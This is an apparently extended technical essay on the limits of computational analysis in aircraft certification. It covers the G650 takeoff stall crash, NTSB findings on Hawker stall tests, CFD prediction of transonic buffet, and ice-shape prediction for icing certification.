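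Gulfstream originally assumed that ground effect lowered the stall angle by 2 degrees. That figure came from wind-tunnel tests of the G650 and matched the one the company had used for earlier jets. In March 2011 the lead flight test engineer reduced it to 1.6 degrees, apparently because he assumed that the maximum lift coefficient was the same near the ground as in free air. On the G650 it was lower near the ground. The same month, engineers raised the shaker setting from the equivalent of 11.6 degrees to 12.3 because the shaker kept going off and spoiling tests. Even with both old figures, the shaker would have started 0.4 degrees too late.

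### Two warnings explained away

The G650 had already stalled twice during takeoff tests, in November 2010 and March 2011. Both times it rolled 8 degrees to the right, and the crew recovered. The first time, the test team blamed the pilot for raising the nose too far, and nobody is known to have asked whether the wing had stalled.

After the second event, the pilots first attributed it to a stall. One of them and the lead engineer then saw in the data that the angle of attack had reached only 11.5 degrees. They expected a stall at 13 degrees or more, so they ruled out a stall and blamed sideslip. Analysis after the accident showed that the wing had stalled at 11 degrees.

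The engineers used a wrong prediction to dismiss a correct test result. Any company that relies more on analysis will run this risk more often. The NTSB concluded that the data from the earlier flights were enough to work out the real stall angle, but nobody had analyzed them thoroughly.

### The simulation that Gulfstream didn't run

The NTSB placed even more weight on the takeoff speeds, noting that Gulfstream could have tested safely without knowing the exact stall angle if the speeds had been right.

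Gulfstream had set V2 at the legal minimum, 1.13 times the reference stall speed. It then worked backward to the speeds for liftoff and for raising the nose, using the speed differences from an older jet, the G550. This assumed that the G650 could reach 35 feet at that V2, but it couldn't, at least not with a technique that ordinary pilots could repeat. The test team should have questioned the target speed, but it kept refining the technique.

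After the accident, Gulfstream calculated the speeds with a desktop simulation of the whole takeoff. For the conditions of the accident flight, V2 rose from 135 to 150 knots and the liftoff speed from 132 to 140. At 150 knots the wing needs a 19% lower lift coefficient than at 135 to produce the same lift, so it flies at a smaller angle of attack, further from the stall.

This is much easier than computing a stall. The simulation only has to calculate how quickly the airplane gains speed and height while the pilot raises the nose, and the NTSB suggested that even geometrical diagrams of the takeoff could have supported a simple check. Gulfstream also had a ground simulator, but the project's test pilot said it was too inaccurate for checking the speeds, and an engineer said a dedicated program would have taken too much work. The NTSB thought the simulator was probably good enough to investigate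 the problem.

This accident strongly supports doing more analysis before a test, but a simulation would have helped only if people had acted on it. Eleven overshoots in one morning were already good evidence that the target speed was wrong. The NTSB also blamed an aggressive schedule and weak technical oversight.

CFD could also have helped predict the stall angle. Gulfstream computed that the ground reduced it by up to 3.25 degrees, which was much closer to the actual reduction than the wind tunnel's 2 degrees. This is surprisingly accurate, since codes can do badly near maximum lift. It probably helped that the engineers compared the same wing with and without the ground, so some errors cancelled, as they do for a radome. But Gulfstream ran the calculation after the accident, when it already had flight data, so this was not a blind prediction.

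Gulfstream then used the CFD results to set safety margins for its flight tests. It also began running simulations at the test site and said it would stop testing if the airplane handled abnormally or performed worse than predicted. This is a good use for a simulation that isn't accurate enough to replace a test, because a disagreement between the simulation and the flight test can reveal a problem before it becomes dangerous. Gulfstream repeated the takeoff tests successfully, and the FAA certified the G650 in September 2012.

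### Guidance on stalls near the ground

Gulfstream's mistaken assumption about maximum lift was not unusual. The NTSB found that the technical literature was contradictory, and it cited a 2007 peer-reviewed paper by an engineer at another manufacturer that made the same assumption. The NTSB asked the FAA to tell manufacturers about the accident and advise them to consider that maximum lift might be lower near the ground. It was asking for better analysis and did not call for new stall tests.

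An industry working group covered stall in ground effect as one of ten topics in the FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Phase 2 Final Recommendation Report* (2017). The FAA then added or revised guidance on such stalls in Change 1 to its flight test guide, dated September 16, 2025, nearly 13 years after the NTSB's report. The FAA describes the change as a response to several NTSB recommendations. Like the rest of the guide, the new guidance isn't binding, and an applicant may propose another way to show compliance.

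Analysis is especially valuable for stalls near the ground because testing them at full scale is so dangerous. A crew that stalls at 10 feet lacks the recovery time it would have in a deliberate stall at 15,000 feet. One of Gulfstream's aerodynamicists told investigators that flight tests couldn't refine the estimate, since nobody expected the airplane to reach its stall angle near the ground. The precautions for takeoff tests in NASA's *Flight Test Safety Database* include analyzing how ground effect changes the stall speed and stall angle, which helps teams keep the test away from the stall.

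### Hawkers that need their own stall tests

A G650 stalled because its designers misjudged how that type of airplane behaves. Certain Hawker business jets have a different problem, which is that two airplanes built to the same drawings may stall differently. The NTSB describes this problem in *Establish Pilot Training and Experience Qualification Criteria and Stall Test Plan*, which it issued on January 2, 2026, after two fatal crashes.

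The manual for the Hawker 750, 800, 800XP, 850XP and 900XP requires a stall test after certain maintenance, such as work on the wing's leading edge. About 664 of these airplanes are in service. When mechanics refit the leading edge, its surface may sit no more than 0.02 inches (about 0.5 mm) above the skin behind it or 0.01 inches (about 0.25 mm) below. A ridge in the sealant can also worsen the stall behavior. If the airplane still rolls too much in the stall after mechanics have corrected every defect they can find, they may move a small strip on the leading edge by up to 0.05 inches, and the pilots repeat the test. Moving the strip the wrong way can make the stall worse.

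In normal service, a Hawker crew should never experience a real stall. The stick shaker starts 7% to 9% above the stalling speed, and if the pilot doesn't react, a stick pusher moves the control column forward to lower the nose. A Hawker fails the stall test if it stalls before either device activates, or if it rolls more than 20 degrees and the pilot can't stop the roll with the ailerons.

The NTSB lists several tests that went wrong, including these four:

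| Date | Airplane | Condition of the wing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2005 | Hawker 800XP | Bent vortex generators (small fins that guide the airflow) | Rolled three times and lost about 3,000 feet before the crew recovered |
| May 2006 | BAE 125-800A, an earlier version | Frost near the fuselage, out of the pilots' sight | Rolled repeatedly and lost about 11,000 feet; six people had minor injuries |
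| February 2024 | Hawker 900XP | Probably ice from flying through cloud | Entered a spin; two people died |
| October 2025 | Hawker 800XP | Still under investigation in January 2026 | Three people died |

In 2005 and 2006, neither the shaker nor the pusher worked before the stall. In 2024, the shaker started at the moment of the stall, which was too late to warn the crew. They then applied full power and pulled the column fully back, which made the stall and spin worse.

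### What a simulation of the drawing leaves out

The 2005 airplane stalled normally after mechanics replaced its vortex generators. Its drawings were the same for both flights, so a simulation based on them would have predicted the same stall behavior for both and been wrong about one.

Engineers could still simulate many slightly imperfect wings to learn which defects most affect stall behavior, then tighten the tolerances for those defects or change the design. But the results would describe the fleet as a whole, so a mechanic couldn't use them to determine how a particular airplane will stall.

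Simulating a scan of that airplane's wing instead would be difficult, because the mesh would have to capture steps of a fraction of a millimeter along the whole leading edge, at angles of attack where expert teams still disagree even about a clean wing. The manual requires a flight even though it sets precise tolerances, which suggests that the manufacturer did not trust measurements alone. A scan in the hangar would also miss frost that forms during the climb.

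Variation between airplanes also limits what a certification flight test can prove. Pilots test a few airplanes, and the regulator assumes that the rest will behave the same way. This is reasonable if the design tolerates ordinary differences in manufacture and wear. The Hawkers are too sensitive to such differences after some kinds of maintenance, so each airplane has to be tested individually.

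Those tests are dangerous. Nine people died in the G650 crash and the two recent Hawker crashes, all on flights meant to establish that an airplane was safe or ready for service. The NTSB urged Textron Aviation, which now holds the Hawker type certificate, to set standards for the pilots' training and experience and to write a proper test plan, but it did not ask for an end to the Hawker tests. The manuals for the 800XP and 900XP warned pilots to be ready for unacceptable stall behavior but gave no procedure for recovering from it.

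Finding suitable pilots may be difficult. A former Hawker production test pilot told investigators that no school teaches these flights, and because the airplanes are out of production, they no longer have production test pilots. Practicing in the air is also risky. In 2003, three people died in a related Hawker Siddeley jet when an instructor asked a trainee to demonstrate an approach-to-landing stall. A ground simulator would be much safer, but the 2024 and 2025 crews' simulator training concentrated on recognizing and avoiding stalls. To prepare pilots for an abrupt roll or a spin, the simulator would need a realistic model of how a defective wing stalls, which is what engineers find hardest to calculate.

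## Finding where high-speed buffet begins

At cruising speed, a wing can start to shake at much less lift than the maximum it can produce at low speed, because a shock wave on its upper surface makes the airflow separate. The manufacturer of a new airplane has to find the conditions at which this shaking, called buffet, begins. Test pilots decide when it has begun, which makes those conditions unusually hard to calculate.

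### How the shock starts to oscillate

As the angle of attack rises, the shock on top of the wing gets stronger and at first moves back. Eventually the flow separates, either at the foot of the shock or near the trailing edge, and the shock starts to move forward. Buffet begins at a slightly higher angle.

In *Buffet and Buffeting Characteristics of High Agility and Transport Aircraft*, Breitsamter describes the cycle that follows. The growing region of separated flow pushes the shock forward. The pressure jump across the shock is smaller there, so the flow reattaches and the shock moves back until the flow separates again. The cycle continues without any gust or control movement.

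*Mechanisms of transonic buffet over supercritical airfoils revealed by direct numerical simulations* (Soldati, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the first simulation of turbulent buffet to compute every eddy, on an airfoil at Mach 0.7. At an angle of attack of 5 degrees, the shock moved by no more than 2% of the chord, the distance from the airfoil's front edge to its rear. It moved by up to about 5% at 6 degrees and 18% at 7 degrees. The same pattern of oscillation was already present, very weakly, before the flow met their definition of buffet, so the exact onset depends partly on the threshold chosen.

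Researchers still disagree about what sustains the oscillation. In one account, the moving shock sends disturbances through the separated flow to the trailing edge, where they produce sound waves that travel forward and disturb the shock again. In another, the whole flow becomes unstable beyond a critical angle, much as the wake of a cylinder starts to swing from side to side above a certain speed. Soldati and colleagues found evidence consistent with both, since the travel times of the disturbances and the sound waves added up to roughly the measured period. But they also cite earlier simulations in which the region the sound is supposed to cross played only a marginal role. This matters for certification because it is hard to argue that a code that works on one wing will work on another without knowing what controls the onset.

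On an airliner's swept wing, patches of separated flow called buffet cells form behind the shock and travel toward the wingtip. In *Scale-resolving simulations and data-driven modal analysis of turbulent transonic buffet cells*, Lusher and Sansica (2026) simulated these cells on an infinitely long wing with up to 35 degrees of sweep and found that they were 1 to 1.5 chords apart. The cells became strong only when the flow at the shock was already largely separated. On complete wings, the cells cause most of the unsteadiness, while the back-and-forth motion of the shock that dominates on airfoils weakens or disappears.

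Engineers express these frequencies as a Strouhal number, the frequency times the chord divided by the airspeed. It is about 0.05 to 0.1 for the shock's back-and-forth motion and 0.2 to 0.4 for the cells. The Common Research Model has a mean chord of about 7 meters and cruises at 252 m/s, so the shock would oscillate at 2 to 4 hertz and the cells would pass at 7 to 14 hertz. Breitsamter puts the speed of the cells at a quarter to half of the airspeed. At 95 m/s, cells 8.75 meters apart would pass a given point on the wing about 11 times a second, near the middle of the 7 to 14 hertz range. A large wing has natural vibrations at similar frequencies, so buffet can shake the whole airplane.

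### Why the onset limits altitude and weight

At Mach number M and air pressure p, a wing of area S needs this lift coefficient to carry weight W at load factor n:

CL = nW / (0.7 p M² S)

Buffet begins when the lift coefficient, CL, reaches a value that depends mainly on the Mach number. An airplane can therefore reach that value by climbing into thinner air, carrying more weight or turning more tightly.

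The cruise figures for the Common Research Model imply a weight of about 237 tonnes. To keep the customary 0.3 g margin at 35,000 feet, the airplane must be able to reach a lift coefficient of 0.65 before buffet begins. If buffet actually begins at 0.62, the airplane has to weigh 11 tonnes less or cruise about 1,000 feet lower. If the manufacturer learns this only in flight tests, the airplane may carry less or burn more fuel than promised.

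The formula also makes testing easier. Many combinations of weight, altitude and load factor give the same lift coefficient, so the test team can reduce most of the envelope to one curve of lift coefficient against Mach number. Measuring that curve takes fewer flights than the size of the envelope suggests, so replacing them with calculations would save less. Calculating the curve before the airplane is built would be more useful than replacing the flights.

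### What pilots have to establish

Section 25.251(e) of the Code of Federal Regulations applies to airplanes with a design dive speed above Mach 0.6 or a maximum operating altitude above 25,000 feet. The applicant must determine the load factor at which perceptible buffeting begins, in the cruise configuration, at all the speeds, weights and altitudes to be certified. The resulting envelope must leave enough room for normal operations, and the manufacturer publishes it in the flight manual. Accidental excursions beyond the envelope that are likely to happen must not be unsafe.

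Paragraph (d), which forbids perceptible buffet in straight cruising flight, depends on that envelope. In its draft flight test guide, the FAA asks the crew to start at a typical cruise speed, at a weight and altitude that leave a margin of 0.3 g before buffet begins. The crew then accelerates to VMO/MMO in straight flight and checks that there is no buffet on the way.

The word "perceptible" is the main obstacle to calculation. The FAA wants the boundary to come from pilots' judgment or from a measurement correlated with it, because there is "no predetermined criterion for buffet level at the pilot station". Some applicants have used a vertical acceleration of ±0.05 g, but the FAA warns that the right figure varies between airplanes and that the accelerometer's response can affect the reading. Applicants who want to use a measured level should first compare readings from the accelerometer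 they plan to use with a pilot's assessment.

At 11 hertz, an acceleration of 0.05 g means a movement of only about a tenth of a millimeter in each direction. To predict the onset as the rule defines it, an engineer would have to calculate how pressure fluctuations on the wing produce such a small movement in the cockpit, and know whether a pilot would notice it.

Pilots also have to fly beyond buffet onset to show that nothing dangerous happens there. On a swept wing, separation can reduce lift near the tips first. The center of lift then moves inboard and forward, which pushes the nose up and tightens the maneuver. The FAA allows only mild pitching that the pilot can readily control, and he or she must be able to return promptly to 1 g with the primary pitch control alone.

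These tests continue to a load factor that lets the pilot recover at around 2.5 g, unless shaking or some other effect strongly deters the pilot from pulling harder. A stick shaker is not enough of a deterrent. The crew has to test a range of conditions because the highest speed, weight and altitude do not always give the worst behavior. The FAA notes that the most critical cases have sometimes begun near 2 g at speeds below MMO. Simulating these maneuvers would raise the same difficulties as simulating a low-speed stall.

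### Predicting the onset on a rigid wing

Engineers can try to predict when the flow over a rigid wing becomes unsteady, how large the loads are in deep buffet, or how much the cockpit of a flexible airplane shakes. Each prediction is harder than the one before, and most published successes are for rigid wings.

The least computationally demanding method uses steady RANS, which does not compute any unsteadiness. Engineers run it at several angles of attack and look for the point where separation starts to bend the lift curve. Breitsamter describes a common industry rule that puts the onset where the lift curve crosses a line parallel to its straight part, shifted by 0.1 degrees. Another rule puts the onset where separated flow covers 4% of the reference wing area. Researchers chose the 4% figure by comparison with the 0.1-degree rule, so the two rules are not independent.

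Such rules can work because much of the flow is still attached when buffet begins. *Physics-Assisted Reduced-Order Modeling for Identifying Dominant Features of Transonic Buffet* (2023) cites several studies in which steady RANS agreed with flight data through the onset. The paper itself uses a different rule, a reduction of 0.1 in the slope of the lift curve. The choice of rule can shift the predicted onset.

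Stability analysis finds where buffet begins without an arbitrary threshold. The engineer starts from a steady RANS solution and calculates whether a small disturbance would grow or die away. The disturbance changes in proportion to e^(σt), where t is time, and buffet begins at the angle of attack where σ turns from negative to positive. *Buffet Onset Prediction with the Linearized Frequency-Domain Method* (Quero, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) applies a less computationally demanding version of this analysis to the OAT15A, an ONERA airfoil. It predicts onset between 3.1 and 3.2 degrees, while the measured value is about 3.0.

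*USM3D-ME Buffet Simulations of the ONERA OAT15A Airfoil for DPW-8/AePW-4* (Jamal, Pomeroy and Kelly, 2025) shows how sensitive ordinary RANS can be to the mesh on the same airfoil. The study ran the same code and turbulence model on two meshes, with about 150,000 and 134,000 cells. The solution never oscillated on one mesh, but began to oscillate at 2.5 degrees on the other. These were steady calculations, so the oscillation was between successive iterations, not in real time. The paper concludes that RANS can capture the onset of buffet with some accuracy, but that capturing its physics requires a time-accurate simulation.

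Unsteady RANS follows the flow through time but still models all of the turbulence. *A Numerical Investigation of the Aeroelastic Interaction* (2025) compared it with measurements on an airfoil at Mach 0.72. The predicted buffet onset was 5.1% too high and the predicted buffet frequency was 6.1% too low.

| Method | Airfoil | Predicted onset | Measured onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability analysis | OAT15A, Mach 0.73 | 3.1 to 3.2 degrees | About 3.0 degrees |
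| Steady RANS, first mesh | OAT15A, Mach 0.73 | No oscillation up to 3.9 degrees | About 3.0 degrees |
| Steady RANS, second mesh | OAT15A, Mach 0.73 | Oscillation from 2.5 degrees | About 3.0 degrees |
| Unsteady RANS | Another case, Mach 0.72 | 4.31 degrees | 4.1 degrees |

On an airliner wing, the lift coefficient rises by very roughly 0.1 per degree of angle of attack. An error of 0.2 degrees would therefore change the lift coefficient at onset by about 0.02, equivalent to several hundred feet of altitude for the Common Research Model. An error that size is acceptable in early design but noticeable in a flight manual.

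The measurements are uncertain too. *Experiments on an airfoil with adjustable pitch and heave under transonic buffet* (2026) reports new tests of the OAT15A in the wind tunnel that produced the earlier data. With the airfoil held still at 3.5 and 3.7 degrees, the pressure fluctuations were decreasing, which suggested attenuated rather than fully developed buffet. If repeated tests of one airfoil can differ this much, a calculation that misses the measured onset by 0.1 degrees may be as accurate as the test.

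Methods that need more computing do not always give better results. In the earlier work that Jamal and colleagues review, a hybrid method in which the user chooses where to apply LES reproduced buffet at the measured angle, but a standard hybrid method did not reproduce it even at higher angles. Another study found that unsteady RANS matched the measurements so well that WMLES might not be worth the extra computing. However, large time steps can delay the predicted onset, and the choice of numerical scheme can also shift it.

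There is much less evidence for complete airplanes. *Studies of Transonic Aircraft Flows and Prediction of Initial Buffet Onset* (2024) applied LES to the Common Research Model and defined onset as a 10% oscillation in lift. In level flight, that would be about 0.1 g if the airplane moved as one rigid body, twice the threshold some applicants have used for the acceleration pilots feel. The paper suggests that LES may be able to predict onset. Because there were too few data for a full-scale airplane, it used a simple airfoil for a more controlled test.

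Quero and colleagues also analyzed the Common Research Model. Their method found the same dominant unstable modes as a stability analysis that requires more computation. This agreement helps verify the method, but both calculations could share an error in the underlying flow solution. An earlier stability analysis, *Global instability of wing shock buffet* (2018), used the bent shape of the wing measured in the wind tunnel. For a new airplane, the engineer would have to predict that shape as well.

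Different codes also disagree at a lift coefficient of 0.65, which the airplane needs to keep its 0.3 g margin. NASA's *AVIATION 2024 Touch Base* (2024) reports that results in a previous AIAA workshop on the Common Research Model were consistent up to about 0.61 and then spread widely.

### Loads in deep buffet

Well beyond buffet onset, engineers need to know how strong the pressure fluctuations are, where on the wing they act and at what frequencies. These fluctuations determine how hard buffet shakes the structure and how quickly it causes fatigue. Steady RANS cannot predict them.

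Hybrid methods and LES have produced some good results here. *Development of improved numerical tools for Certification by Analysis(CbA)* (2025), from Japan's space agency, JAXA, describes simulations of the Common Research Model in buffet using a hybrid method, which applies LES to only part of the flow. The results were within 5% of the experiment, about as accurate as WMLES. The comparison seems to concern total lift, which is a weak test of the loads because fluctuations on different parts of the wing can cancel.

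*Modal Analysis of Buffet Effects Induced by Ultrahigh Bypass Ratio Nacelle Installation* (2026) reports a stricter comparison on the XRF-1, an Airbus research design. A hybrid simulation accurately reproduced the average surface pressure and its variance, or how strongly the pressure fluctuates. It also agreed well with the measured frequencies at the shock. The buffet occurred on the underside of the wing, where a very large engine housing had disturbed the flow, so the result does not directly validate the method for the usual buffet on the upper surface.

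The choice of hybrid method still matters. *Simulation of transonic buffet with an automated zonal DES approach* compared three methods on the Common Research Model at flight Reynolds numbers. Unsteady RANS and one hybrid method gave similar frequencies (Strouhal numbers of 0.2 to 0.65) and similar movement of the buffet cells. The other hybrid method predicted a strong interaction between the separated flow and the shock, and an engineer would need measurements to know which prediction to believe.

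AIAA's drag and aeroelastic prediction workshops have a joint Buffet Working Group to compare codes on the same cases. By May 2024, 77 people had signed up for its meetings (NASA, 2024). The Buffet Working Group's *Test Case 2a* (2025) compares simulations of the Common Research Model at Mach 0.85 with Japanese wind-tunnel data. Two of its four angles of attack, 1.22 and 2.29 degrees, are below buffet onset, and two, 4.84 and 5.89 degrees, are above it. The case can test predictions of established buffet, but the gap of more than 2.5 degrees is too wide to test whether a code predicts the onset angle correctly.

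The recommended simulation is also short. It lasts as long as the air takes to travel 30 chord lengths, or about 0.8 seconds of flight for the full-size airplane. About nine buffet cells would pass in that time, but the slower shock motion would complete two or three cycles at most. The organizers tell participants that they may need longer runs to resolve the frequencies well.

More detailed simulations still need an enormous amount of computing. Lusher and Sansica used about 648,000 GPU hours for their set of simulations, each with 7.5 billion mesh points. Their Reynolds number was only 500,000, compared with about 30 million for the Common Research Model in cruise. A mesh for the cruise Reynolds number would need about 2,000 times as many points, according to the scaling law for LES that resolves the flow down to the wall. WMLES would need far fewer, but Breitsamter considers even unsteady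 RANS and hybrid methods too computationally demanding for more than selected cases in a design program.

Breitsamter suggests training neural networks on simulations or measurements to estimate the flow in other conditions. This could save a lot of computing within the range of the training data. The networks would need to be used carefully near the edge of the envelope, because similar models trained only on attached flow failed on stalled wings.

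### From the wing to the pilot's seat

*Transonic aeroelasticity* (2020) explains that industry usually predicts buffet in two steps. Engineers first find the loads on a rigid wing and then calculate how the flexible structure responds to them. The method works if the wing's vibration has little effect on the airflow.

On an airfoil, that assumption can fail badly. If the airfoil can pitch or move up and down, the flow's oscillation may shift to the structure's frequency, an effect called lock-in. This coupling also appeared in the airfoil experiments of 2026. Breitsamter reports that lock-in is less pronounced on complete wings, which supports using the two-step method. But the wing's vibrations interact mainly with the higher buffet frequencies, which belong to the cells that dominate on an airliner.

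In a calculation that includes the interaction, the flow code and the structural code have to exchange data as they run. According to NASA, one of the Buffet Working Group's aims is to test codes on such coupled simulations, but the group's Test Case 2a keeps the wing's shape fixed. To predict what the pilot feels, engineers would then have to calculate how the vibration travels from the wing through the fuselage to the cockpit. None of the simulations described above included that step.

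The FAA's guidance may still allow some analysis, because it accepts a boundary correlated with pilots' judgment. A manufacturer could ask pilots to find the onset at several Mach numbers, check which computed lift coefficient or separated area matches their reports, and use that relation to compute the rest of the boundary. The FAA does not describe such a method, so the manufacturer would have to persuade the agency that the relation holds between the Mach numbers flown. The manufacturer would still have to make the flights beyond the onset.

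Participants in NASA's 2025 review proposed predicting buffet onset, deep buffet or both as a possible next challenge for the agency, but Coleman and colleagues report that they reached no consensus on any new topic. The joint AIAA workshop was scheduled for June 6 and 7, 2026. *AePW-4 High-Angle Working Group Meeting* (Chwalowski, 2026) says the organizers planned to present the workshop's main findings at an AIAA conference in 2027.

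## Ice on the wing: analysis draws the shape and tests measure the effect

Stall and buffet are hard to calculate even when engineers know the exact shape of the wing. In icing conditions they don't know it, because ice builds up on the front of the wing during flight. Manufacturers have still relied on calculation for decades to predict the shape of the ice. They attach a copy of the predicted shape to a real wing and fly the airplane to measure the effect. The rules require this analysis, which is unusual, and also require tests to check it.

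### How ice grows

Cloud droplets can stay liquid well below 0°C and freeze when they hit something. Small droplets mostly follow the air around the front of a wing, while larger ones have too much inertia to turn and strike it. The share of the water in the wing's path that strikes a given point is the collection efficiency, β. Water arrives there at the rate

ṁ = β × LWC × V

where LWC is the liquid water content of the cloud and V is the airspeed. Laurendeau, Bourgault-Côté and colleagues (2022), in *Summary from the 1st AIAA Ice Prediction Workshop*, describe a swept wing that spent 20 minutes in an icing wind tunnel at 103 m/s, with 0.5 grams of water per cubic meter and air at −7°C. Most codes put β at the very front of the wing at about 0.63, which means 32 grams of water per square meter every second. If all of it froze on the spot, the ice would be about 4 cm thick by the end.

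Whether water freezes where it lands on the wing depends on how quickly it loses heat. Each gram releases 334 joules as it freezes, and the passing air has to carry most of that away. The share of the water that freezes where it lands is called the freezing fraction. In cold, fairly dry clouds the fraction is 1, and the result is rime, a milky ice that roughly follows the outline of the wing. Closer to 0°C, some of the water flows back before it freezes and forms glaze, a clearer ice that often grows into two horns, one above the front of the wing and one below. On swept wings, the ice can also form a row of separate scallops.

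Heating the front of the wing can melt the ice without evaporating the water, which then runs back and freezes behind the heated area. Engineers call this runback ice, and it can form a ridge along the span.

### Why a small ridge costs so much lift

Air moves fastest over the upper front of the wing, and that region supplies much of the lift. A horn or ridge of ice there makes the flow separate at its tip. At low angles of attack, the flow soon reattaches, leaving only a bubble of slow air behind the ice. The bubble grows with the angle until the flow no longer reattaches, so the wing stalls at a lower angle than a clean wing would. Even thin, rough ice can lower the stall angle, because it slows the air near the surface.

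The position of the ice matters as much as its size. In wind-tunnel tests at the University of Illinois in the 1990s, Sam Lee and Michael Bragg put a quarter-inch ridge on an airfoil with an 18-inch chord. At the worst position, about 12% of the way back from the leading edge, the maximum lift coefficient fell from about 1.5 to less than 0.3.

Losses on a swept airliner wing are usually smaller but still serious. *Large-Eddy Simulation of an Iced Swept Wing* (Craig Penner, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) compares simulations with measurements on a model based on the Common Research Model. The tabulated errors imply that at an angle of attack of about 11.5 degrees, the measured lift coefficient was 0.96 without ice and 0.80 with a simplified, roughened ice shape. The ice also more than doubled the drag.

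### What the rules require

The eCFR's *§ 25.1419 Ice protection* requires any manufacturer that wants approval for flight in icing to show by analysis that the ice protection is adequate. The manufacturer must then fly the airplane or its components in "measured natural atmospheric icing conditions" to verify the analysis, check for anomalies and demonstrate that the protection works. Where necessary, it must add laboratory tests, flights in dry air, or flights in artificial icing, such as a spray from a tanker airplane. CS 25.1419, which appears with EASA's *CS 25.1411 General*, has almost the same wording.

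Unlike most flight rules, § 25.1419 starts from the analysis, probably because no test program could find every dangerous cloud. The clouds that the manufacturer has to consider are in Appendix C to Part 25, which rests largely on flight measurements from the 1940s:

| | Continuous maximum | Intermittent maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Type of cloud | Layered | Cumulus |
| Median droplet diameter | 15 to 40 µm | 15 to 50 µm |
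| Highest water content | 0.8 g/m³ | About 3 g/m³ |
| Standard width of the cloud | 17.4 nautical miles | 2.6 nautical miles |

Half of the water is in drops larger than the median diameter. A crew that flies in natural icing for a few weeks will sample only some of these combinations, and rarely the worst one. Instruments on the test airplane record the droplet size and water content so engineers can run the code for the same cloud and compare the results.

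Section 25.1419 requires that the airplane "be able to safely operate" in these clouds, which left room for argument about how well it had to fly. The FAA's *Airplane Performance and Handling Qualities in Icing Conditions* (2007) set specific standards. Its new § 25.21(g) applies most of the flight rules in subpart B, including the stall rules, to an airplane carrying ice, but exempts it from most of the buffet rule.

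The standards allow some loss of performance. Under § 25.125, the manufacturer can keep the normal approach speed if the ice would raise it by no more than 5 knots. For the 700 kN airplane in the earlier stall-speed example, which approaches at 139.1 knots, 5 knots corresponds to a loss of nearly 7% in maximum lift. Beyond that, the crew has to fly faster in icing, and the airplane needs a longer runway. The manufacturer therefore has a commercial reason to find out exactly how much lift the ice removes.

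Two advisory circulars describe accepted methods. AC 20-73A (2006) covers ice protection, including how to calculate where droplets strike and how to test the result. AC 25-25A (2014) covers performance and handling and, according to the FAA, includes the icing material that used to be in the flight test guide.

### From a computed shape to a flight in dry air

The usual procedure has four steps.

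1. **Compute the ice.** Engineers run an ice-growth code for many combinations of cloud, speed, altitude and flap setting. The best known is LEWICE, from what is now NASA's Glenn Research Center. It computes the airflow, traces the droplets to the surface, works out how much water freezes at each point, and adds a layer of ice. It then repeats the process with the new shape.
2. **Choose the critical shapes.** One important case is a 45-minute hold, in which the airplane circles inside the cloud while it waits to land. Others are the ice that collects before the crew turns on the protection, and the ice left after a failure.
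3. **Build copies.** Technicians make the shapes from materials such as foam, wood or plastic and attach them to the airplane. The copies should match natural ice in location, general shape, thickness and texture. As Craig Penner and colleagues note, AC 25-25A gives a default roughness height of 3 mm if the manufacturer cannot justify another texture.
4. **Fly in clear, dry air.** Test pilots measure the stall speed, stall warning and handling with the artificial ice attached. Separate flights in natural icing check whether the real ice resembles the predictions and whether the airplane behaves as expected.

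The artificial ice stays the same throughout a flight, whereas natural ice grows, melts or breaks off. Pilots can therefore repeat a stall under the same conditions, in good visibility and with plenty of altitude.

Regulators trust the analysis to show where water will strike, how far back the ice protection must reach, and roughly what shape the ice will take. They do not normally accept it as proof of the stall speed or how the airplane handles in the stall. The analysis can be inexact as long as the artificial ice is at least as harmful as the real ice, so engineers try to err on the severe side.

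It is not always clear which side that is. The largest shape may not be the worst one, since a small ridge in a bad place can reduce lift more than a large lump at the very front. The ice-growth code does not calculate how each shape affects the stall, so engineers have to rely on experience, wind-tunnel tests or CFD to narrow down the candidates for the critical shape before the flights.

### How accurate the predicted shapes are

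AIAA held its first Ice Prediction Workshop online in July 2021. It offered eight main cases and eight optional ones, all with public measurements. Laurendeau and colleagues report results from 21 teams, only four of which ran all eight main cases. All but one of the teams used RANS for the airflow. The simplest test of ice growth used an unswept airfoil with an 18-inch chord, sprayed for five minutes:

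| | Rime case | Glaze case |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | −23°C | −7.1°C |
| Median droplet diameter | 30 µm | 15 µm |
| Water content | 0.42 g/m³ | 0.81 g/m³ |
| Computed ice per meter of wing | 0.334 to 0.382 kg | 0.248 to 0.501 kg |
| Agreement on shape | Good, except for three outliers | Very poor at the horns |

In the glaze case, the highest predicted ice mass was twice the lowest. Of the 22 sets of results, 18 had the right thickness at the very front, but only three had the right horns, which disrupt the airflow most. A NATO exercise in 2001 had found a similarly large spread for glaze, so two decades of better CFD had not solved the problem. Some of the disagreement comes from natural variation in the ice, because when NASA repeated the glaze test, the horns appeared in similar places but varied in size.

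Laurendeau and colleagues suspect that heat transfer is the main cause. On the swept wing described earlier, the codes mostly agreed about how much water arrived. Their values for the heat transfer coefficient h, which measures how readily the air removes heat, ranged from 200 to 950 watts per square meter per degree. A rough heat balance shows why this matters:

freezing fraction ≈ h × (degrees below 0°C) / (ṁ × 334 J/g)

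The formula leaves out evaporation and the heating of the air as it slows down, which partly offset each other. With 32 grams of water per second and air at −7°C, the lowest value of h gives a freezing fraction of about 0.13, so most of the water runs back and freezes elsewhere. The highest value gives about 0.6, so most of the water freezes at the front. For rime, all of the water freezes on arrival, so the same error in h has little effect.

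Roughness makes heat transfer from ice harder to predict, because a rough surface loses heat faster than a smooth one. *Large-eddy simulations of heat transfer from iced surfaces* (Zabaleta, 2025) used WMLES on ice roughness and found substantial errors in the traditional formulas that convert measured roughness into a form simpler codes can use. The roughness was too large compared with the boundary layer for the formulas' assumptions to hold. Heat conduction within the ice also mattered.

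The second workshop, in Vienna in June 2023, focused on three-dimensional ice. AIAA's *2nd Ice Prediction Workshop Welcome and Introduction* (2023) lists 15 organizations that submitted results. They simulated a small, slow wing and two sections of a large swept wing. According to AIAA's *IPW 2 case descriptions* (2023), the sections of the large wing spent 29 minutes in the spray at temperatures from −3.6°C to −26°C. AIAA received between 14 and 18 sets of results for each case.

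Laurendeau (2023), in *Notes from IPW2 primer discussions*, observes that the spread of results for rime, the easy kind of ice, seemed wider than at the first workshop, perhaps because of the smaller scale or lower Reynolds number. He also wanted the test conditions defined more clearly, so that participants could not work backward from the measurements to make their results fit.

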